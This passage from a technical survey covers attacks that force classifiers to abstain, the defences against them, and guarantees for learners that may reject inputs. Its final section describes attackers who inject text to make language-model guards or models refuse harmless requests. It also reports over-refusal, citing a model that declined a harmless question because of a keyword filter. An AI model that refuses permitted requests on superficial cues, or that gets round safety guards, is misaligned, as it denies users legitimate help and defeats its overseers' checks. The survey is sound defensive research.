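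Researchers can use these proofs to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. Tramèr surveyed 14 published defences that detect adversarial inputs and found that the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One claimed 75% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.9, which implies 75% ordinary robust accuracy at 1.45, while the best known classifier achieved 30%. The implied classifier would be very slow, so the claim could still be true, but Tramèr argues that nobody knows how to use extra computation at test time to gain that much robustness. More likely, the detectors were tested against weak attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors.

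Results for certified methods closely match the predicted factor of two. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% at a perturbation budget of 4/255, while a certified selective classifier had 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%.

### How CPR decides what to reject

Chen and colleagues turned the rejection band into a practical defence called CPR (consistent prediction-based rejection). It starts with an adversarially trained classifier and adds a check when an input arrives:

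1. Record the label that the classifier gives to the input.
2. Use a fixed number of projected gradient descent steps to look for a nearby point with a different label, staying within a set distance called the consistency radius.
3. Run the classifier on the last point reached. If its label differs from the recorded one, abstain. Otherwise, return the recorded label.

The search is deterministic and starts at the input itself. CPR needs no retraining when the operator changes the penalty for rejection, although a different radius might then be preferable. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues used a radius of 0.1 and 20 steps, chosen so that the system would reject about 1% of the clean images that the classifier labelled correctly. On CIFAR-10 and the SVHN house-number dataset, they used a radius of 0.0055 (about 1.4/255) and ten steps, with a target of 5%.

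The check makes each prediction much slower. With ten search steps, CPR needs ten forward and ten backward passes through the network, plus two forward passes to compare the labels. It runs these passes on every input, including those that nobody has attacked.

CPR can also miss a nearby boundary because its search is approximate. In the theorem, $f_b$ identifies exactly which inputs lie within the band, but CPR accepts an input if ten or twenty gradient steps end at a point with the same label. An attacker can look for inputs on which this search fails.

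### Attacks that force a rejection or an accepted error

Testing CPR at a given point on the robustness curve takes two attacks on each image. The inner attack searches within $\alpha\varepsilon$ for a perturbation that CPR rejects, and the outer attack searches within $\varepsilon$ for one that CPR accepts and mislabels. Let $h_j(x)$ be the base classifier's probability for class $j$, and let $T(x)$ be the point where CPR's own search ends.

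Chen and colleagues designed three inner attacks. The simplest lowers the classifier's largest probability, much like the underconfidence attacks on ordinary selective classifiers. If the classifier is unsure at the perturbed image, CPR's search will probably find a different label nearby. Another attack lowers the largest probability at both $x'$ and $T(x')$. The third aims directly at the disagreement that causes a rejection. For each class $j$, it maximises

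$$\log h_j(x')-\log h_j(T(x')),$$

so that the classifier favours class $j$ at the perturbed image and disfavours it at the end of CPR's search. The strongest outer attack makes the wrong answer consistent instead, by maximising $\log h_j(x'')+\log h_j(T(x''))$ for each wrong class $j$.

The attacks cannot easily compute gradients through $T$, because $T$ is the result of another search. They run CPR's search exactly when calculating the objective, but treat $T(x)$ as equal to $x$ when calculating the gradient. This approximation is reasonable when the consistency radius is small, but less accurate for the larger radius on MNIST. Each attack ran for 200 steps with several starting points and step sizes. Chen and colleagues counted an image as a failure if any of the attacks succeeded.

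An evaluation with just one of the inner attacks could have greatly underestimated how easy forced abstention was, because the strongest attack depended on the base classifier. On MNIST, with a base classifier trained by standard adversarial training, the attack on both points left 12.3% of images robust at the full budget, while the disagreement attack left 65.8%. With a base classifier trained by TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also rewards accuracy on clean images, the disagreement attack was the strongest and left 0.4%.

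Attacks also targeted the rejection scores of the other methods. For CCAT on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy with detection was 27.7% under an outer attack designed to produce confident wrong labels, compared with 43.7% under the attack from the original CCAT paper.

### Results on digits, house numbers and photographs

The following table compares CPR with CCAT and with TRADES plus an ordinary confidence threshold. Values are total robust losses, so lower is better. The first three columns of results use the perturbation budget used in training, which is 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other two data sets. The last column uses a larger budget than in training, 0.4 for MNIST and 16/255 for the others. The step loss penalizes rejecting inputs changed by up to 5% of the budget.

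| Data set | Method | Step | Ramp, t = 1 | Ramp, t = 4 | Step, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | TRADES with threshold | 0.061 | 0.095 | 0.065 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | CCAT | 0.926 | 0.972 | 0.894 | 0.994 |
| MNIST | CPR on adversarial training | 0.039 | 0.295 | 0.059 | 0.097 |
| MNIST | CPR on TRADES | 0.042 | 0.292 | 0.058 | 0.133 |
| SVHN | TRADES with threshold | 0.472 | 0.480 | 0.473 | 0.874 |
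| SVHN | CCAT | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CPR on adversarial training | 0.442 | 0.479 | 0.444 | 0.853 |
| SVHN | CPR on TRADES | 0.380 | 0.409 | 0.381 | 0.813 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES with threshold | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.501 | 0.849 |
| CIFAR-10 | CCAT | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CPR on adversarial training | 0.433 | 0.464 | 0.435 | 0.829 |
| CIFAR-10 | CPR on TRADES | 0.429 | 0.457 | 0.430 | 0.781 |

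CPR on TRADES had the lowest loss in every test on SVHN and CIFAR-10, but the losses were still high. Even at the training budget, an attacker could cause a penalized failure on more than 40% of CIFAR-10 images. CPR's largest advantage was on MNIST at the larger budget, where the confidence threshold failed on every image and CPR failed on about one in ten.

CPR was outperformed on MNIST when the rejection loss fell slowly as the change to the input grew. At $t=2$, its best loss was 0.130, compared with 0.075 for TRADES with a threshold. It was also outperformed at $t=1$ and, by a smaller margin, at $t=3$. At $t=1$, CPR did worse than adversarial training (0.153) and TRADES (0.107) without a reject option. Chen and colleagues explain that MNIST digits are easy to classify after a small change, whereas CPR tends to reject large changes, and a slow fall in the rejection loss makes those rejections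 add more to the total.

These MNIST losses depend heavily on a straight line that Chen and colleagues drew between their measurements at half the budget and at the full budget. They measured nothing in between, where CPR's error rises from a low value to almost 100%. If most of the rise came close to the full budget, CPR's loss at $t=2$ would be roughly 0.05, and it would beat TRADES with a threshold. If the rise came just after half the budget, CPR would lose by much more than it does with the straight line.

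The two ends of the curve show how many correct answers an attacker can turn into abstentions, and they do not depend on that line. The table gives robust accuracy at the training budget. The fourth column uses the single strongest inner attack for each system, so combining the inner attacks could lower those figures.

| Data set | Base training | Without a reject option | CPR, any rejection an error | CPR, rejections of perturbed images free |
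|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adversarial | 84.7% | 12.3% | 96.1% |
| MNIST | TRADES | 89.3% | 0.4% | 95.8% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 45.1% | 42.6% | 55.8% |
| SVHN | TRADES | 52.0% | 51.0% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 47.6% | 44.4% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 48.7% | 45.9% | 57.1% |

The difference between the last two columns is the share of images that the system answered correctly when clean and for which the attacks could force an abstention but not an accepted error. This share was 95.4% on MNIST with TRADES and about 11% on both SVHN and CIFAR-10. The true rate of forced abstention is probably higher, because an attacker could also force abstentions on many of the images that the outer attack made the system mislabel.

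Forcing those abstentions on MNIST took large changes. When Chen and colleagues counted only rejections within a fifth of the budget, or 0.06 per pixel, CPR's error was 4.3%. CCAT failed on 99.4% of images after changes of 0.02 in the test with the larger budget. CPR therefore makes forced abstention much harder than CCAT does, but doesn't prevent it when the attacker can use the full budget.

CPR rejected 1.6% to 2.0% of clean MNIST images and 9.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The 5% target on CIFAR-10 applied only to images that the classifier labelled correctly, and CPR also rejected many that the classifier would have mislabelled. Chen and colleagues measured robustness on 1,000 images from each data set and ran each experiment once, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

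CPR's results are plausible under Tramèr's theorem. The theorem implies that if CPR has 57.1% accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an inefficient classifier exists with 57.1% accuracy at 4/255. That is below the best known accuracy at 4/255, which Tramèr puts at about 79%. A stronger attack on CPR could still exist.

### What CARL and ATRO charge for rejection

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, had already tested a rule like CPR's as a baseline, rejecting inputs within a chosen distance $\gamma$ of the boundary. They proved that an attacker can cause an accepted error on at most the share of inputs that $f^*$ gets wrong or that lie within $\varepsilon-\gamma$ of its boundary. This corresponds to the second step of Chen and colleagues' proof. Laidlaw and Feizi did not analyse forced abstention, because their framework does not penalise a system for rejecting perturbed inputs.

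Their own method, CARL (Combined Abstention Robustness Learning), gives the network an extra output for abstention and trains it together with the ordinary classes. It aims to minimise

$$R_{\text{nat}}+\lambda R_{\text{adv}},$$

where $R_{\text{nat}}$ counts wrong labels and rejections on clean inputs, and $R_{\text{adv}}$ counts only accepted errors within the budget. Raising $\lambda$ makes accepted errors rarer but leads to more abstentions on clean inputs. One of its training losses for a perturbed input is $-\log(p_y+p_\bot)$, where $p_y$ and $p_\bot$ are the probabilities of the right label and of abstention. If $p_y$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1 while $p_\bot$ rises from 0 to 0.8, this loss doesn't change, so it does nothing to discourage forced abstention.

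On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with this loss and $\lambda=1$, CARL answered 68.1% of clean images correctly, abstained on 30.0% and mislabelled 1.8%. Six attacks together could make it accept and mislabel 35.8% of the images. With $\lambda=4$, that figure fell to 13.9%, but CARL abstained on 45.3% of clean images, so an attacker who wants abstentions may not need to do much.

Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO*, charge for rejecting both clean and perturbed inputs. ATRO (adversarial training with a rejection option) trains a classifier $f$ and a separate rejection function $r$, and the system abstains when $r(x)\le0$. For two classes labelled −1 and +1, it tries to minimise the worst case within the budget of

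$$\mathbf 1\{y f(x')\le0\ \text{and}\ r(x')>0\}+c\,\mathbf 1\{r(x')\le0\},$$

with a constant cost $c$ between 0 and 1/2. This is Chow's cost of rejection with an attacker added. An input that an attacker can force the system to reject, but not mislabel, adds $c$ to the total.

ATRO minimises a smoother loss in training, and part of that loss increases as the lowest value of $r$ within the budget falls, so training directly discourages forced abstention. For a linear rejection function $r(x)=\langle x,\theta\rangle$, the lowest value within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ is exactly $\langle x,\theta\rangle-\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_1$. Suppose $\theta=(2,-1)$ and $x=(0.5,0.3)$, so $r(x)=0.7$ and $\lVert\theta\rVert_1=3$. A budget of 0.1 can lower $r$ only to 0.4, so the system still answers, but a budget of 0.25 can lower it to −0.05 and force an abstention. For neural networks,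 ATRO has to search for the worst perturbation, as adversarial training does, and Kato and colleagues prove no bound on its error.

The methods and measures assign these costs:

| Method or measure | Rejecting a clean input | Rejecting a perturbed input | Accepted error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust error with detection | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CARL | 1 | 0 | λ |
| ATRO | c | c | 1 |
| Total robust loss, step or ramp | 1 | Falls to 0 as the change grows | 1 |
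| CPR curve at α = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

CPR's results look different under a constant rejection penalty like ATRO's. Suppose that rejecting a clean image counts as a full error and a forced rejection of a perturbed image counts as a fraction $c$ of an error. The total loss is then $(1-c)R_\varepsilon(f,0)+cR_\varepsilon(f,1)$. At the measured ends of the curve for TRADES, adding CPR reduces this loss on CIFAR-10 if $c$ is below about 0.75, but on MNIST only if $c$ is below about 0.07. If an operator's fallback is a tenth as bad as a wrong answer, the operator would be better off without a reject option on MNIST at the full budget, even though CPR more than halves the robust error with detection there.

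### Losses that training can minimise

The quantities in the cost table change in jumps, like the deferral cost in router training, so training needs a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is calibrated if minimizing it also minimizes the real loss. Without calibration, training can minimize the surrogate and still produce a system that abstains or answers at the wrong times.

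*Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani, 2025) studies this problem for linear classifiers, giving conditions that a surrogate loss must meet to be calibrated and showing that convex surrogates fail. Convex losses are popular because, with a linear model, they have no local minima that can trap training. The paper also gives negative results for surrogates with quasi-concave conditional risk, a property that was enough for calibration in adversarial classification without a reject option. Adding a reject option therefore makes it harder to choose a sound training loss.

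ATRO trains with convex surrogates, so this result raises doubts about whether its training finds the best system. The result may not apply to ATRO's neural networks, because Shah and colleagues analysed only linear classifiers. They propose two non-convex alternatives, the shifted double ramp loss and the shifted double sigmoid loss, and argue from experiments that both meet the conditions. They tested these losses against perturbations only on synthetic data. It remains unclear whether either would help a deep network resist forced abstention.

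### Training a separate verifier

A different approach leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network, the verifier, to decide when to reject the classifier's answers. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) starts the verifier as a copy of the classifier, then trains it to recover the true label from perturbed images. The perturbations are chosen to mislead the classifier, weaken the verifier's support for the true label, and make the image resemble the wrong class in the classifier's internal activations. After training, the system abstains if the verifier gives too little probability to the classifier's answer. The verifier adds only one forward pass, which takes far less computation than CPR's search.

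The thresholds were set to reject about 5% of clean images, and the system rejected 5.6% of them in the CIFAR-10 tests. At a perturbation size of 8/255, about 57% of the adversarial images that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier, compared with 51% on STL-10, another set of photographs. Protection depended on the kind of perturbation. An attack measured in the $\ell_2$ norm got past the verifier 96% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 38% on STL-10.

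These rates measure accepted errors. To force an abstention, an attacker would leave the classifier's correct answer unchanged and lower only the verifier's probability for it. The verifier's training should make this harder, because the verifier is trained to recover the true label from perturbed images. But those images are also perturbed to mislead the classifier, a constraint that an attacker seeking abstentions doesn't have. Measuring the system's resistance to forced abstention would require an attack like CPR's inner attack, aimed at the verifier with the rejection thresholds held fixed.

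## Guarantees for learners that may abstain

The theorems on rejection bands and robust detection assume a limit on how far an attacker can move an input, but many attackers do not need to keep their changes small. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) describe spammers who get explicit images past filters with conspicuous distortions, such as a large coloured rectangle over the picture. A guarantee that covers arbitrary inputs needs a different assumption, usually that a fixed rule from a known class determines every label. One such class is the straight lines that divide a plane into two halves.

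The size of the guarantee depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can shatter, meaning that its rules can label the inputs in every possible way. Rules that label a number positive if it is at or above some cut-off have $d=1$. They can give one number either label, but they cannot make the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger one negative. Intervals on a line have $d=2$, and straight lines in a plane have $d=3$.

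### Arbitrary test inputs

In the model Goldwasser and colleagues study, the learner first trains a classifier $h$ on $n$ labelled inputs from a distribution $P$. The test batch starts as $n$ new inputs drawn from $P$, but an attacker who knows everything, including $h$ and the learner's code, can replace any number of them with any other inputs. The learner sees the whole unlabelled test batch before deciding which inputs to reject.

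The learner must see the batch before it decides which inputs to reject. Otherwise, an attacker could find one input that the learner accepts and misclassifies, then submit it repeatedly. The method therefore suits systems that work in batches or can revise earlier answers, such as an image filter that rechecks each day's uploads.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, takes an error tolerance $\varepsilon$ (a share of the test batch here, not a perturbation budget) and works as follows:

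1. Train $h$ so that it makes no errors on the training data.
2. Search the class for a classifier $c$ that agrees with $h$ on every training input but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test batch, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop and use $h$ to label everything that remains.

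Suppose the class consists of cut-off rules, the largest negative training input is 40, the smallest positive one is 50, and $h$ puts the cut-off at 45. The test batch has 1,000 inputs, with 200 between 45 and 50 and ten between 40 and 45. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, Rejectron finds that a cut-off of 50 fits the training data equally well but disagrees with $h$ on 200 test inputs, or 20% of the batch, so it rejects everything between 45 and 50. The best remaining candidate disagrees with $h$ on only ten inputs, so the algorithm stops, and $h$ mislabels at most those ten.

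The error guarantee holds because the true rule is always one of the candidates in step 2. If $h$ were wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, the true rule would disagree with $h$ on those inputs, and the algorithm would continue. The guarantee on rejections holds because Rejectron never rejects a training input. Genuine test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so with enough data Rejectron is unlikely to reject many of them.

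With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of the test batch that the system accepts and mislabels and the share of the original test inputs that it would reject are both at most

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta .$$

Both shares shrink like $\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With $d=10$ and $n=100{,}000$, this rate is 1%, while the full formula gives about 5.9%. Halving the rate takes four times as much data. Ordinary learning without an attacker has a rate of $d/n$, or 0.01% here. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some classes, no learner facing an attacker can beat $\sqrt{d/n}$ by more than a constant factor.

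An operator can also lower the limit on rejections by allowing more errors. For the same $d$ and $n$, setting the allowed error rate $\varepsilon$ to 2% limits rejections of original inputs to about 17.6%, while setting it to 20% limits them to about 1.8%.

### Why forced abstention escapes the bound

The rejection guarantee covers the original inputs, before the attacker changes them. In the cut-off example, the 200 test inputs between 45 and 50 could be genuine inputs that an attacker moved down from just above 50. Rejectron would have answered the originals correctly, so none of them counts toward the bound, even though the system returns ⊥ on all 200 altered inputs.

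For the batch that the system actually receives, the guarantee is much weaker:

$$\text{share rejected}\ \le\ \varepsilon^*+\text{share of inputs altered}.$$

With $\varepsilon^*$ at 5.9%, an attacker who alters 30% of the inputs could push rejections up to 35.9%, and one who alters all of them faces no limit on rejections. But unaltered genuine inputs that the system rejects can make up at most 5.9% of the batch, however the attacker changes the rest.

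Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse test inputs drawn at random from another distribution $Q$. Writing $\rho_P$ and $\rho_Q$ for the share that the system rejects under each distribution, they show that

$$\rho_Q\le\rho_P+\lvert P-Q\rvert_{\text{TV}} .$$

The last term is the statistical distance between the two distributions, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same input. This distance does not depend on how visible a change is. Suppose every genuine image has only even pixel values, and an attacker adds 1 to each value. Nobody would notice the difference, but no altered image could have come from $P$, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows the system to reject everything.

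A tighter bound applies when an attacker only changes how common genuine inputs are. If no input is more than three times as common under $Q$ as under $P$, and the system rejects 1% of inputs from $P$, it rejects at most 3% from $Q$.

Rejectron makes small attacks harder than these bounds suggest. In the cut-off example, if an attacker moved only 30 inputs into the gap and no others were there, the disagreement would be on 3% of the batch. This is below the 5% tolerance, so the system would answer all 30. The attacker would have to alter more than 50 inputs to force abstentions there. A higher tolerance would increase that number, but it would also allow more accepted errors.

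The paper's experiment tested whether classifiers would accept inputs they misclassify, rather than whether they could be forced to abstain. The researchers trained classifiers on eight handwritten lower-case letters, then filled half of a test set with thousands of copies of misclassified letters, changing one pixel in each copy by at most 4 of 256 levels. SelectiveNet, which decides what to reject without seeing the test batch, failed on these copies. A simpler variant of Rejectron trained a second model to tell training inputs from test inputs. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors on the test set and rejected few ordinary letters.

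### Injecting inputs into a stream

Many systems have to answer each input as it arrives, without waiting for a batch. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, modelled this as a game of $T$ rounds. In each round, the attacker either lets nature draw a genuine input from a fixed distribution or injects an input of its own. The attacker has to decide before seeing what nature would have drawn. The learner answers or abstains and then sees the correct label, but never finds out which inputs were injected. Its total error is

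$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\{\hat y_t\notin\{y_t,\bot\}\}\;+\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\{\hat y_t=\bot\ \text{and input } t \text{ is genuine}\}.$$

Mistakes count against the learner on every input, but abstentions count only on genuine inputs. If the learner could not abstain, an attacker could force a number of mistakes proportional to $T$, even for cut-off rules, by choosing inputs closer and closer to the boundary.

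The attacker in this model can add inputs but cannot alter genuine ones. A genuine image that someone intercepts and perturbs counts as an injected input, so the learner can reject it without penalty. The theorems therefore don't limit forced abstention by perturbation. They do limit attacks in which correctly labelled inputs from the attacker make the system reject other people's inputs. The poisoned messages that made SpamBayes unsure about a victim's mail worked similarly, although a real mail filter may not meet the assumption that a fixed rule from a known class determines every label.

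Free abstention on injected inputs also leaves out the fallback's workload, so an attacker could overload the reviewers without raising the learner's error.

For cut-off rules, the simplest learner works well. It answers only when all the rules that fit the labels so far agree, so it never makes a mistake. It abstains only on inputs between the largest known negative and the smallest known positive. Among any $i$ genuine inputs, only the two nearest the cut-off, one on each side, could fall in that gap if the learner had seen all the others. Genuine inputs arrive in random order, so the chance that the $i$th is one of those two is at most $2/i$. Adding these chances over 10,000 rounds gives at most about 19 expected abstentions on genuine inputs. Injected inputs can only narrow the gap, since their labels are correct.

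### When the learner knows the distribution

A learner that never risks a mistake can abstain far too often on richer classes. Even for intervals, an input in a region where the learner has seen no positives might belong to a tiny interval it hasn't found yet, so the learner has to abstain. Goel and colleagues therefore designed a learner that sometimes guesses, but only when a wrong guess would teach it a lot.

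The learner needs to know the distribution of genuine inputs. It uses this to calculate $\rho_k$, the probability that the rules still consistent with the labels seen so far would shatter $k$ fresh genuine inputs. A high value means that the remaining rules still disagree in many ways. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with $k=d$.
2. For each new input, calculate what $\rho_k$ would become if its label were 0 and if it were 1.
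3. If both values are at least 60% of the current $\rho_k$, abstain. Otherwise, predict the label with the larger value.
4. When the true label arrives, discard the rules that contradict it. If $\rho_k$ is now at most $T^{-k}$, reduce $k$ by 1.

Once $k$ reaches 0, the learner answers only when all the remaining rules agree.

When a prediction is wrong, the true label is the one with the smaller value, so each mistake cuts $\rho_k$ by at least 40%. It takes at most about $2k\log T$ such cuts for $\rho_k$ to fall from 1 to $T^{-k}$, which limits the number of mistakes at each level.

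The learner rarely abstains on genuine inputs because it has already reduced $\rho_{k+1}$ to $T^{-(k+1)}$ or less. If both labels leave $\rho_k$ high, the remaining rules often shatter the new input together with $k$ others, and this would happen often on genuine inputs only if $\rho_{k+1}$ were large. The chance of abstaining on a genuine input is therefore at most $5/T$ in each round, or about five expected abstentions per level over the whole stream.

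The theorem bounds expected mistakes by $d^2\log T$ and expected abstentions on genuine inputs by $6d$. With $d=3$ and $T=10{,}000$, these bounds are about 83 mistakes and 18 abstentions, however many inputs the attacker injects. With stricter thresholds for reducing $k$, the learner would have at least a 95% probability of never abstaining on a genuine input, but the bound on mistakes would rise to about 142.

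The learner does not need the labels of inputs on which it abstains, so the guarantees hold even if the fallback never returns them. The learner must know the distribution, however, which is a much stronger requirement. Edelman and Goel later pointed out that estimating the necessary probabilities in the obvious way would take $T^{O(d)}$ samples, far more than the length of the stream for most classes.

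### When the distribution is unknown

If the learner doesn't know the distribution, it has to estimate its uncertainty from past inputs, some of which the attacker may have chosen. Goel and colleagues solved this problem for classes with $d=1$. In these classes, the inputs can be arranged in a tree so that each rule disagrees with a fixed reference rule only on inputs along a single path.

The learner keeps a count of past inputs whose labels would be uncertain if it hadn't seen them. When a new input's label is uncertain, the learner predicts the reference label if a mistake would reduce this count by about $\alpha$ or more, and abstains otherwise. Each round adds at most 1 to the count, so the learner can make at most $T/\alpha$ mistakes. A genuine input is attackable if some choice of injected inputs would make the learner abstain on it. In any set of genuine inputs, at most $\alpha$ are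 attackable. The $i$th genuine input is therefore attackable with probability at most $\alpha/i$, and the expected number of abstentions is at most about $\alpha\log T$. Choosing $\alpha=\sqrt{T/\log T}$ makes both bounds $\sqrt{T\log T}$, or about 303 for $T=10{,}000$.

In a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, Heinzler (2025) found an error in the original version of this algorithm. That version predicted whichever label had the larger count. With cut-off rules and enough negative inputs, it would always predict positive in the uncertain region, and its mistakes would not reduce the count, so the argument for limiting mistakes failed. Heinzler restricted predictions to the reference label and repaired the proof that few inputs are attackable. Goel and colleagues adopted the revised algorithm in a later version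 of their paper.

Goel and colleagues also gave an algorithm for axis-aligned rectangles in $p$ dimensions. It makes at most $\sqrt{pT\log T}$ mistakes and $2\sqrt{pT\log T}+2p\log T$ expected abstentions on genuine inputs. They left the problem open for other classes.

### The price of not knowing

Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that for some class with $d=1$, every learner that doesn't know the distribution has an expected total error of at least order $\sqrt T$, even against an attacker that only adds inputs and plans all of them in advance. The difference between $\log T$ and $\sqrt T$ is therefore not due to a weak algorithm.

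The proof uses a large tree in which the true rule labels one path from the root positive and everything else negative. For $T=10{,}000$, the stream has roughly 100 blocks of 100 inputs. Each block contains random children of one node on the path, and only one of that node's children is positive. One block, chosen at random, is genuine, and the attacker injects the rest.

The learner cannot identify the genuine block, so each abstention has a 1 in 100 chance of falling on a genuine input. Its best prediction is "negative", which is wrong with probability 1/100 until the positive child appears. Allowing for blocks in which that child has already appeared, answering still adds at least about 1/272 to the expected error on average. Any strategy therefore has an expected total error of at least about 37. A learner given the distribution would identify the genuine block, abstain on the others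 without penalty, and make at most one mistake.

Edelman and Goel also extended the upper bounds to more classes. Their learner keeps a score that adds up the remaining uncertainty over small groups of past inputs, and it predicts only if a mistake would reduce the score by at least $\alpha$. For straight lines in a plane, the groups are pairs of points, and the learner tracks which point in each pair could lie further in the direction the line faces. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it makes at most $T^2/\alpha$ mistakes and abstains on at most $\sqrt\alpha$ genuine inputs. Setting $\alpha=T^{4/3}$ makes both bounds $T^{2/3}$, which is about 464 for $T=10{,}000$.

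They proved a more general bound of $T^{1-1/k}$ for classes with inference dimension $k$. The inference dimension is the smallest $k$ such that, among any $k$ inputs, the label of at least one follows from the labels of the others and from comparisons of how strongly the rule favours each. Straight lines in a plane have an inference dimension of 5, so the general bound gives them a weaker guarantee of $T^{4/5}$, or about 1,585. Both upper bounds hold even if the attacker chooses each injection in response to the learner's earlier answers.

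### Any class with finite VC dimension

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, proposed AbstainBoost, which works for every class with finite VC dimension without knowing the distribution. It combines many weak learners that estimate shattering probabilities from past inputs. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/3, and up to constants, it makes at most $T^{3\alpha}$ mistakes and has an expected

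$$d^2\log^{5/3}(T)\cdot T^{1-\alpha}$$

abstentions on genuine inputs. At $\alpha=1/4$, both grow like $T^{3/4}$, which is slower than the stream itself. The logarithms make the guarantee weak for streams of ordinary length, however. Even with $d=1$ and a constant of 1, the bound on abstentions exceeds the total number of inputs until the stream reaches about 500 million.

This guarantee covers attackers who plan every injection in advance. Yu and Blanchard proved a similar bound against attackers who adapt to the learner, for linear classifiers in any number of dimensions. Edelman and Goel had left this case open beyond two dimensions. It is still unknown whether any learner can achieve such a bound against adaptive attackers for every class with finite VC dimension.

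Yu and Blanchard also proved that learners cannot avoid a trade-off between the two kinds of error. For some class with $d=1$ and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, an attacker can force either $T^{\alpha}/32$ expected mistakes or $T^{1-\alpha}/2$ expected abstentions on genuine inputs. For $T=10{,}000$, an attacker can force at least three expected mistakes on a learner that keeps expected abstentions below 50, and at least 31 on one that keeps them below five. An operator who doesn't know the distribution therefore has to risk more wrong answers to reduce the number of genuine inputs that an attacker can make the learner reject.

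The table lists the main bounds, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors except in the row for a known distribution. Only Rejectron's model lets the attacker alter genuine inputs.

| Learner or limit | Distribution of genuine inputs | What the attacker may do | Mistakes | Abstentions on genuine inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejectron | Unknown, with clean labelled samples | Alter or replace any test input | Share of $\sqrt{d/n}$ | Share of $\sqrt{d/n}$, unaltered inputs only |
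| Level-based learner, any class | Known | Only add inputs | $d^2\log T$ | $6d$ |
| Reference-label learner, $d=1$ | Unknown | Only add inputs | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Rectangles in $p$ dimensions | Unknown | Only add inputs | $\sqrt{pT}$ | $\sqrt{pT}$ |
| Straight lines in a plane | Unknown | Only add inputs | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Inference dimension $k$ | Unknown | Only add inputs | $T^{1-1/k}$ | $T^{1-1/k}$ |
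| AbstainBoost, any class | Unknown | Only add inputs, planned in advance | $T^{3\alpha}$ | $d^2T^{1-\alpha}$ |
| AbstainBoost, linear classifiers in $p$ dimensions | Unknown | Only add inputs | $T^{3\alpha}$ | $p^{4.67}T^{1-\alpha}$ |
| Lower limit for some class with $d=1$ | Unknown | Only add inputs, planned in advance | At least $T^{\alpha}$, or else → | At least $T^{1-\alpha}$ |

### Noisy labels

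All the bounds in the table assume that one rule in the class labels every input correctly, including the attacker's. Real data rarely fits a rule exactly. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that when the best rule is wrong on up to a share $\eta$ of both training and test inputs, no learner can guarantee that its error rate on test inputs and its rejection rate on genuine inputs will both be below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. If the best rule is wrong 2% of the time, that limit is 5%, and more data does not reduce it.

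When labels in a stream are noisy, a single label no longer proves that a rule is wrong, so a learner that discards every contradicted rule could soon discard the true one. In a thesis, Heinzler adapted the simple learner for cut-off rules to randomly flipped labels, and proved bounds on its expected mistakes and abstentions when an attacker injects inputs whose labels have the same kind of noise. Heinzler describes this as the first theoretical analysis of such an attacker with noisy labels. The shattering method is harder to extend to noise, because it relies on each mistake permanently ruling out a large share of the remaining possibilities.

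## Forced refusals in language-model systems

A language-model service can decline a request in two main ways. A guard, a separate classifier, may score the request as unsafe and block it. The model itself may also reply that it cannot answer, either because its developer trained it to refuse harmful requests or because the operator told it to answer only from certain documents. An attacker who gets text or an image into the model's input can force either kind of refusal.

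### How a refusal differs from low confidence

Unlike a confidence threshold, a guard scores how harmful a request looks, so it can block a question the model would have answered confidently and correctly. An attacker may need to add only one convincing sign of harm to force a refusal, but must lower every high logit to make a MaxLogit detector flag an in-distribution input as novel.

A model that answers from documents often has no separate score for deciding when to abstain. Instead, the operator instructs it in the prompt to reply "I don't know" if the documents don't contain the answer. Any refusal is then part of the text the model generates, and the operator has no threshold to adjust. Because refusals vary in wording, experimenters often use a second language model to judge whether a reply answers the question.

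A refusal is forced only if the system would have answered without the attacker's interference. Models also refuse harmless requests when no attacker is involved, a fault known as over-refusal. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) attributes over-refusal largely to superficial cues, such as safety-related keywords. For example, *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro would not answer a question about where *Sex and the City* takes place, because it triggered a filter for sexual content.

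### Text that makes a guard block safe requests

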